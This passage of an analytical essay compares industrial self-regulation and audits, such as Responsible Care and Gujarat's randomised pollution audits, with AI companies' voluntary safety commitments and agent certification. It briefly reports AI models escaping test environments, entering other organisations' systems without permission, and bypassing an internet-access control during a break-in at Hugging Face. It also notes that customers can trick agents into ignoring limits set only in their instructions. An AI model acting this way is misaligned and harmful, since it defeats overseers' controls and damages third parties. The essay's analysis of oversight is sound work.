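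The association's own figures have the same weakness. It requires members to publish environmental data, but even a large fall in their combined emissions can't show what would have happened without the code. King and Lenox found that toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry dropped by nearly half from 1987 to 1996, while members were improving hardly any faster than they had before the code. The members' total can also fall because a heavy polluter has left the association, or because members have cut a large quantity of something fairly harmless.

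Certification did not measurably reduce accidents either. Li and colleagues' 2014 paper covered 1,460 plants and only 150 accidents. Adding up its yearly figures gives the following totals.

| Period | Accidents at members' plants | Per year | Accidents at non-members' plants | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004, before certification | 32 | 3.2 | 59 | 5.9 |
| 2005–2010, after certification | 23 | 3.8 | 36 | 6.0 |

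The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), used a smaller sample of 1,136 plants and again found no significant effect.

With so few accidents, the study could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement. At the old rate, members would have had about 19 accidents in the six years after certification began, and they actually had 23. If the auditors had prevented a third of the expected accidents, members would have had about 13, but chance could also produce a gap of that size. A reduction of 69 percent would have left about six, and the study would probably have detected that. So certification is unlikely to have had a dramatic effect on accidents, but it could have had a modest one.

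### Why accidents and pollution might differ

The studies of the code's early years suggest that it reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by noting that a company bears much of the cost of its own accidents, through damaged equipment, compensation and higher insurance premiums. People who live near the plant bear most of the harm from its pollution, and at the time the law did not restrict several of the chemicals that companies had to report. Reducing accidents can also cost less, because managers can prevent some by being more attentive, whereas cutting pollution often means buying new equipment or redesigning a process.

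Preventing accidents costs a company little (a low c in the earlier model) and may even save money, so the company needs only a reminder. Cutting pollution costs a lot (a high c), and a company has little reason to pay for it under a code that never punishes anyone.

If this is right, outside checks should matter most where the harm falls on outsiders. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2014, when certification seemed to have reduced pollution but not accidents. The published studies found no clear effect on either, so they no longer support that conclusion. But they don't refute it, because the auditors had no emissions limit to enforce. A company could pass its audit with a well-run system for pursuing modest goals. Nobody has tested what would have happened if the auditors had measured emissions and the association had expelled the worst members.

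Another possible explanation is that non-members caught up on safety, perhaps because the law began to require all companies to do what the code had required of members. When Li and colleagues applied Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's method to the years from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. They thought the code might have helped only in its early years, or that other companies might since have copied its methods.

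The timing does not fit very well with the idea that non-members were steadily catching up, which should have shrunk any advantage members had. In a 2017 appendix, Li, Khanna and Vidovic reported no significant advantage for members from 1995 to 2004, but weak evidence that members had fewer accidents from 2005 to 2010. The later result might even be a sign that certification helped, although Li, Khanna and Vidovic did not find this when they tested certification more directly.

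The appendix also raises a problem for the original accident study. That study's estimate of 69 percent depends on companies with a high share of strictly regulated releases being more likely to join, but in the data for 1995 to 2004, such companies were, if anything, less likely to be members. The two samples differ, so this does not prove the earlier study wrong.

Differences in measurement could also explain part of the contrast. A death at work is hard to conceal, while companies report their own emissions. King and Lenox suggest that members may have reported their releases more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. If joining the code led companies to keep better records, some of the 15.9 percent increase could be pollution they had previously failed to count.

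I think the explanation based on who bears the harm is still the most plausible of these, mainly because it doesn't require the code to have worked in an unusual way. It would also apply to AI agents. If an agent deletes a paying customer's files, its vendor may lose the customer, so vendors have their own reasons to share ways of preventing this. If the agent overloads a stranger's website, or leaks the details of someone who has never used it, most of the harm falls on people who don't pay the vendor. A code without penalties would probably do less to prevent these failures.

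It would also be much harder to find out. The chemical studies were possible because federal law made non-members report their emissions and serious accidents too. If only members had reported, the association could have announced a large fall in their pollution, and nobody could have shown that non-members had cut theirs by as much.

### Ski resorts and ISO 14001

Evidence from other voluntary environmental programmes is mixed. Sustainable Slopes, a programme for American ski resorts, relied on participants to monitor themselves, as Responsible Care did at first. Li and colleagues report that Rivera, de Leon and Koerber examined the programme after five years and found no evidence that participants performed better than other resorts.

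ISO 14001 has a better record. It is an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment, and organisations must pass an outside audit to be certified. Vidovic and colleagues consider Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the most systematic studies of it. Both compared certified plants with uncertified ones over time and found that the certified plants cut their emissions more. However, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) found that outsiders could infer from a certificate that a company was working on its management system, but not that its emissions had fallen.

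The chemical association modelled its 2005 audits on ISO 14001, yet some studies of ISO 14001 found an effect and the studies of Responsible Care did not. One possible reason is that companies usually choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, while every member of the chemical association had to get certified. Plants that volunteer for an audit may be those whose managers already intend to improve. The researchers tried to adjust for this but could not observe managers' intentions. Russo (2009) found that plants that adopted ISO 14001 early had lower emissions, which could mean either that keen managers signed up first or that the standard takes years to work.

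Another possibility is that audits help only companies that want to use the results. A reluctant company can write the procedures, pass the audit and carry on much as before. If so, when an association made audits compulsory, all its members would get certificates but only some would improve, unless the auditors also measured emissions.

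## What AI companies have promised and what they have done

AI companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, and researchers have scored some of them. US law requires chemical plants to report emissions and accidents, but nobody collects similar reports for AI. The scores rest mostly on what companies choose to publish about themselves, so they measure companies' paperwork more than how their products behave.

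### Eight promises and thirty questions

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study AI's risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

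The first seven companies limited their promises to models more powerful than any already on the market, which excluded GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The September group limited theirs to models more powerful than each company's own best model. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. One commitment mentioned "empowering trust and safety teams", so a company got that point if it publicly identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company and gave a source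 and a quotation for each score. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A score of zero therefore means that they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may have kept it in private, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything.

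The average score was 53 percent. The table below shows when companies signed and whether they had joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models.

| Company | Signed | Joined the Forum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | July 2023 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | July 2023 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | July 2023 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | July 2023 | 73.3% |
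| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | 66.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Eight others (average) | September 2023 | No | 44.6% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13.3% |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise the models. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Half of the 16 scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review had asked the seven original companies about their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, those replies also contained more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking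 than of sharing information or helping outsiders report problems.

Some of the low security scores may reflect caution, because describing defences in detail helps attackers. But at least one company satisfied each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

Other points were too easy to get. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the questions about labelling them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. The White House had never defined what "protecting children" required, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undercut it. They doubted that commitments this vague meant much.

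### Why Forum members scored higher

The six members of the Forum averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Every member scored higher than every non-member. The comparison has the same self-selection problem as the early studies of Responsible Care, so it doesn't show that the Forum improved its members' conduct.

The Forum's founders were already the leading developers, and the White House wrote the commitments with businesses like theirs in mind. For example, a question about guarding model weights applies much more to OpenAI than to a company that mostly builds on other companies' models. Six of the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, ended up in the Forum, so we can't use their scores to separate the effect of joining from the effect of whatever made them sign early. The only exception is Inflection, whose low score is consistent with the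 Forum having helped, but one company is too few to tell.

The scoring also slightly favoured members. One question was whether a company belonged to a group that shared information about risks, and seven companies got the point, largely because they were Forum members. Each question was worth 3.3 percentage points, so this one accounts for roughly 3 of the 34 points between members and non-members.

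A better test would compare each company's score before and after it joined. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they can't show whether Amazon and Meta improved after May 2024, or whether the commitments changed what any company did. They recommend that six months after making a promise, companies publish a report on what they did about each part of it.

The scores for labelling AI-generated images are weak evidence that industry groups can help. Eight of the 16 companies made audio or image models. Six of those sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which writes a technical standard for recording where media came from, and all six got full marks for labelling. The other two, Apple and Stability AI, did not, and Apple got zero. Companies that help write a standard presumably like it already, so self-selection is a problem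 here too. But outsiders can look for a label on an image, unlike most of what the White House asked for.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by the end of 2024, bringing the membership to six. The non-profit gives companies a way to share information about risks and publishes technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks, which are companies' own accounts of how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them.

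The Forum does not inspect or punish its members. It resembles Responsible Care before 2005, when the chemical association relied on meetings and advice. Peer pressure may still have some effect, and companies can learn a lot from one another's near misses. But a member that ignored the Forum's advice would risk little beyond other members' disapproval. The Forum's reports could also raise a company's score without making its models safer, because they help members write the kind of document that Wang and colleagues looked for.

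Some of those reports were meant to help companies meet the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The core commitment is to publish a safety framework. Some indirect evidence of how far this practice has spread comes from Staufer and colleagues, who found in 2026 that vendors cited a published framework for half of the 30 agents in their index. Vendors of the other half did not necessarily break a promise, because many agent vendors never signed the Seoul commitments.

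Publishing a safety framework doesn't show that a company follows it. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments, and that Anthropic alone had reported four cases of models entering other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents don't prove that the companies broke their commitments, since even a careful company can have an accident. Disclosing them is also some evidence of openness, because a company that hid its incidents would have looked safer. But it would be hard to argue from these incidents that publishing a framework was enough.

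### What agent vendors leave out

The Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, is more relevant to agents because it covers finished products and not just the models inside them. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, from its price to how a user could stop it in an emergency.

| Type of information | Items sought | No public information found | Share missing |
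|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 240 | 135 | 56% |
| Everything else | 1,110 | 92 | 8% |
| Total | 1,350 | 227 | 17% |

The vendors readily described their products' features and prices but mostly left out safety. They published a safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from the underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents.

A vendor with no listed evaluation may still have done testing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature did not exist. They read documents and tried some demonstrations but did not test how safely the agents behaved, so a vendor with an excellent private testing programme would look the same as a vendor with none. Vendors had four weeks to correct their entries, and 23 percent replied, but only four vendors gave substantive comments.

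A buyer has more reason to doubt a vendor that publishes no safety test results if most vendors that test properly do publish. In a hypothetical market of 100 vendors, suppose 50 test their agents properly and 20 of those publish the results. Of the 80 silent vendors, 30 have tested, so a buyer should lower the chance that a silent vendor tests from 50 percent only to about 38 percent. If 45 of the 50 published, just 5 of the 55 silent vendors would have tested, or about 9 percent. An association could therefore do some good just by making publication normal, because vendors that don't test properly would find it harder to pass as ones that do.

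The index covers only prominent products as of the end of 2025. Smaller vendors may disclose more or less, and some of the 30 vendors have probably published more since. Even so, the companies that sell agents to the public had years of warning that people wanted this information.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX made a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

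1. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company should assess the same controls.
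4. An independent committee of the board should oversee this work, receive the internal and external reports, and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

This improves on 2023 in one important way, because the companies have agreed that an outside auditor should check what they do. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Customers and the public would learn the results only if the company or the auditor chose to publish them.

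Stan (2026) points out in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the accord contains no penalties and at first had no dates. It also adds no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In the earlier model, an auditor raises p, the chance that someone notices a breach, but s, the penalty, is whatever embarrassment a company would feel if the breach became public.

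The promises probably also required little change, because the six companies had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). But the existing controls do not always work. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. An outside auditor might have found that weakness earlier, so the accord could still lead to improvements at companies that already have most of the required practices in place.

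Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord. According to Stan, who draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, the idea grew out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

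Both absent companies had signed in 2023 and joined the Forum. They can now free ride on the accord, benefiting from any public confidence it creates without promising anything. Their absence doesn't show that they are less careful, because a signature is a poor guide to what a company does. Microsoft scored 73 percent on the 2023 commitments, higher than Meta and well above Nvidia's 50 percent, though both of those companies signed in 2026.

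Both sides had political reasons to want a visible agreement. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections were five weeks away. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed for the company, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This gives outsiders a reason to want evidence that the administration didn't produce, though it doesn't show that the administration will go easy on anyone.

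### Deadlines for December and January

Trump announced a task force on AI on 4 October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and it adopted a charter later that month (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, who agreed to the following dates.

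| Step each company agreed to take | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

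The last commitment is weaker than the others because it says only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges also remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

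Dates make the promises easier to check. In January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will be unable to. In 2023, the journalist would have had to ask whether the company was "advancing privacy", which any company could have claimed.

But a company can meet the deadlines without learning anything about its models. A signatory could hire an auditor on December 31, write its minimum standards in January and hold the board meeting on January 31. It would meet every deadline even if the auditor had not examined any models. It could also hire the auditor up to a month before writing the standards for the controls the auditor has to assess. This order may do no harm if the auditor helps expose weak standards early. The useful evidence will come later, if auditors report failures and the companies fix them.

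One of the task force's leaders heads the agency that tested video game shops and published their results, but the December timetable includes no government tests or published scores.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body based on Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to proceed without government oversight.

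*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, draws on The Information's reporting to describe the proposed authority in detail. The authority would write the standards for testing, incident reports and auditors mentioned earlier. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which could deal with much of the vagueness that troubled Wang and colleagues.

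The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The group's candidates for the top jobs included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates. A respected chief executive could make the authority more independent, but only if the founders could not easily dismiss that person or cut its budget.

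Stan reported in late September that the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers. According to 李, the authority is meant to have more force than the Forum. But if membership is voluntary and brings few benefits, a company that dislikes a ruling can leave.

Membership is also undecided. Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. The standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough, as defined by the authority itself. Some people in the industry fear that this would let three large companies set the terms on which their competitors do business. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected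 to who would write them. Both Cohere and the companies he accused have a commercial interest in this argument.

According to 李, public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang helped to stall the government's earlier plan for a public-private AI regulator, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Before the end of September, however, Zuckerberg and Huang were gathering signatures for the accord. Their support made it possible for more companies to sign, but it also suggests that its terms go no further than two sceptics of new rules were willing to accept.

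The overlapping groups leave a patchy map of who has promised what.

| Company | 2023 commitments | Forum member at end of 2024 | 2026 accord | Planning the Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SpaceX | No | No | Yes | No |
| Salesforce | Yes | No | No | No |
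| HubSpot | No | No | No | No |

The gaps are largest among companies that mainly sell agents to businesses. Salesforce, whose Agentforce product lets companies build agents, made the 2023 promises but joined none of the later efforts. HubSpot has made none of these commitments. Microsoft is a large AI developer and also sells Copilot Studio, one of the agent-building platforms in the index, but it has promised nothing under the accord. These companies may have good controls, but no industry body has committed to checking them.

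The founders had not announced a launch by early December. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that it would solve much. According to 李, that person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

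## Can audits find what a vendor would rather hide?

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until the end of December to engage an outside auditor. An outside auditor is more independent than a company's own safety team, but it is still a business that needs customers. If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor that reports serious problems may lose the account to one that doesn't. Other companies may avoid it too once they hear it is strict. Even an auditor that isn't corrupt can respond to this pressure by asking fewer questions or describing a dangerous fault as an area for improvement.

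In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite the case as a warning to companies that rely on such audits. But one disaster can't show how often auditors are wrong. To find that out, someone has to return to the same sites and measure the same things again.

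### Factories in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

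Audit prices suggested that the rules weren't working. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, and both auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a different system. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, most of them textile factories, and randomly chose about half to use the new system in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

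1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

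Re-checking one reading in five makes repeated lying risky. If each false reading has a 20 percent chance of being re-checked, an auditor who files ten has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding a re-check altogether.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems. The table gives approximate shares of readings, and "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

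| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Chimney dust: just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney dust: just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Most of their dust readings fell just below the limit, while the re-checks found 59 percent of plants above it. Auditors seem to have made up numbers low enough to pass but not so low that the regulator would wonder about them.

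The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent without replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new system, which gave them a reason to be accurate.

### Why the plants cleaned up

The new system reduced pollution as well as making reports more accurate. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from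 chance.

The average reduction also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank by nearly half, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, fewer than 10 percent of responses were that severe. In terms of the earlier model, honest audits raised p, the chance of detection, for every plant that broke the rules, but s, the penalty, was large only for the worst offenders, which were the plants that cleaned up.

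Gujarat's auditors also measured pollution itself and compared it with a legal limit. Responsible Care's auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, and their introduction had no discernible effect on emissions. The Gujarat result is therefore better evidence for independent audits that measure outcomes and are backed by a regulator than for audits in general.

Nobody can say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Auditors reported sharply more pollution at the start of the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors got it, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a re-check at one of their plants, presumably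 because they realised they could be re-checked again.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the parts would work separately. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing a better job. With re-checks alone, a plant could still hire an auditor known for leniency. With random assignment but no decent fee, auditors could not afford to take the measurements. An association that copied only the cheapest part could not count on the same result.

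The experiment lasted only two years, and given longer, the people doing the re-checks might have started colluding with auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 a plant and brought benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution. In 2015 the regulator extended the reforms across the state, and its software now assigns auditors at random, so neither its staff nor the auditors can choose who audits a plant.

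### What supply-chain auditors write down

Clothing brands and other large buyers also send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check on matters such as child labour and fire exits. Short and colleagues studied nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large auditing firm carried out at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between factories should not affect the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

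| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
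| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, but possibly by chance |

Unlike the Gujarat study, this one had no re-checks. A team that recorded more violations may have noticed more, or may have recorded minor faults that another team left out. The figures show that the choice of auditor affects the result, but not which auditor was right.

The payment effect is fairly small, at about 8 percent, possibly because the buyers nearly always decided who would pay. A factory that got a bad report often couldn't switch to a more lenient auditor, even when it paid for the audit. In Gujarat, the plants both chose and paid their auditors. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison only suggests that taking away a vendor's power to choose its auditor may matter more than changing who pays.

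The result for returning auditors is hard to apply to AI. New auditors may notice what their predecessors had stopped seeing, but they can also miss a lot because a complicated agent takes time to understand. Duflo and colleagues raise the same problem for financial audits and suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better when an auditor must first learn a client's books. Training auditors seems safer than rotating them. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

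### What an auditor of an agent must examine

An auditor can measure a factory's emissions at the chimney, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on several parts that different companies may control, so an auditor who checks only one part can easily miss the fault. For example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop might run on another company's model, follow written instructions from its vendor, and be able to look up orders and send money.

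| Part of the agent | What the auditor should find out | A change that could make the answer out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which version the agent uses, and how its developer tested it | The developer releases an update |
| Instructions | What the vendor tells the model to do and avoid | The vendor rewrites a sentence to reduce complaints |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent can read, change or spend | The shop connects the agent to its email |
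| Logs | Whether records show what the agent did and who approved it | The vendor shortens the time it keeps records |
| Behaviour under attack | Whether testers can trick the agent into harmful actions | Someone invents a new trick |

An auditor has to look at how the vendor built an agent's limits, because an agent that is only instructed to follow a limit could behave identically in a demonstration to one that lacks permission to exceed it. Suppose the vendor says that the agent never refunds more than $50 without a person's approval. If that limit exists only in the agent's instructions, a clever customer may get the model to ignore it. If the payment system rejects larger unapproved refunds, the limit holds whatever the model does. The auditor should also ask whether the agent has access that it doesn't need, such as to the full list of customers' addresses.

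Auditors need to check logs against something the vendor doesn't control. They could, for example, compare the agent's record of refunds with the shop's bank statements and look for payments that appear in only one of them.

In an adversarial test, the auditor tries to make the agent misbehave, for example by writing to it as a customer who claims to be the shop's manager. A clean result gives only limited reassurance. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 passes make a failure rate much above 1 percent unlikely. But an agent that fails 0.5 percent of the time would pass all 300 more than a fifth of the time, and if it handled 10,000 similar requests a day, it would fail about 50 times a day. Real attackers may also do better than the testers, because they choose the approaches most likely to work.

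All these results describe the agent on the day of the test. A vendor that changes something every week will have made about 13 changes by the next quarterly test. Most will be harmless, but even a small change can matter a great deal. Before the shop connected its agent to email, a customer who tricked it could get an undeserved refund. Afterwards, the same trick might let the customer read other people's messages, even though the model and its instructions were the same. An update by a major developer could also change dozens of certified agents on the same day.

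### AIUC-1

Some agent vendors already pay for outside certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and certifies, audits and insures agents. AIUC is a private company, not a trade association, but it develops the standard through a consortium. Its technical contributors include people from Google Cloud, Cisco, Stanford and MIT, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a computer security non-profit. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification, the standard has 51 requirements, on subjects from data privacy to societal harm.

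A vendor hires an accredited auditor, who first settles which product the audit will cover and how it works. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, describes the next steps. The auditor collects evidence about the vendor's daily practices, legal and governance policies, and technical safeguards. Testers then look for false statements, unsafe use of tools and weakness under attack. The vendor fixes the problems they find before it receives the certificate and a badge for its website. The review of policies and controls happens yearly, and the technical tests at least quarterly.

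This is much better than what the privacy certifier TRUSTe did, because someone tests the product and keeps testing it. The chance to fix faults before the final report also gives the vendor a reason to cooperate, and could make agents safer even if nearly every applicant eventually passes. But if nearly everyone passes, a buyer can't use the badge to tell a vendor that started with two minor faults from one that started with forty serious ones. A careful buyer should ask for the full report, which includes the test results.

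The number of auditors is growing. Schellman describes itself as the first authorised auditor, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November. BSI, the British standards organisation, advertises a similar service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, partnered with AIUC in October to offer assurance on AI systems and agents.

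More auditors can certify more agents, but vendors can also shop around more for a lenient one. Short and colleagues cite research that found auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition. AIUC could counter this by re-checking a random sample of each auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The quarterly tests don't quite do that, because they re-examine the agent and not the auditor's judgement of the vendor's policies.

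AIUC has conflicts of interest. It writes the standard. It also accredits the auditors and underwrites insurance based on the standard, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. Critics compare this to the credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused a lot of damage.

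The founders' argument has some force, since an insurer that pays claims has a reason to care about accidents that TRUSTe lacked. But a vendor can buy the certificate without the insurance, and then AIUC has no claims to worry about. Mindgard also mentions media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer, so its losses would depend on its agreements with whoever pays the claims. And an insurer can make money from a risky customer by charging more. If AIUC expected a careless vendor to cost it $50,000 a year in claims, it could refuse to certify the vendor or sell it a policy for $70,000. The high price might still push the vendor to improve, but the public would see the same badge. Damage that the policy doesn't cover would not affect the calculation.

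In the nuclear industry, INPO graded the plants and a separate company, NEIL, insured them, so the inspectors did not earn more when NEIL sold another policy.

### Badges and incidents

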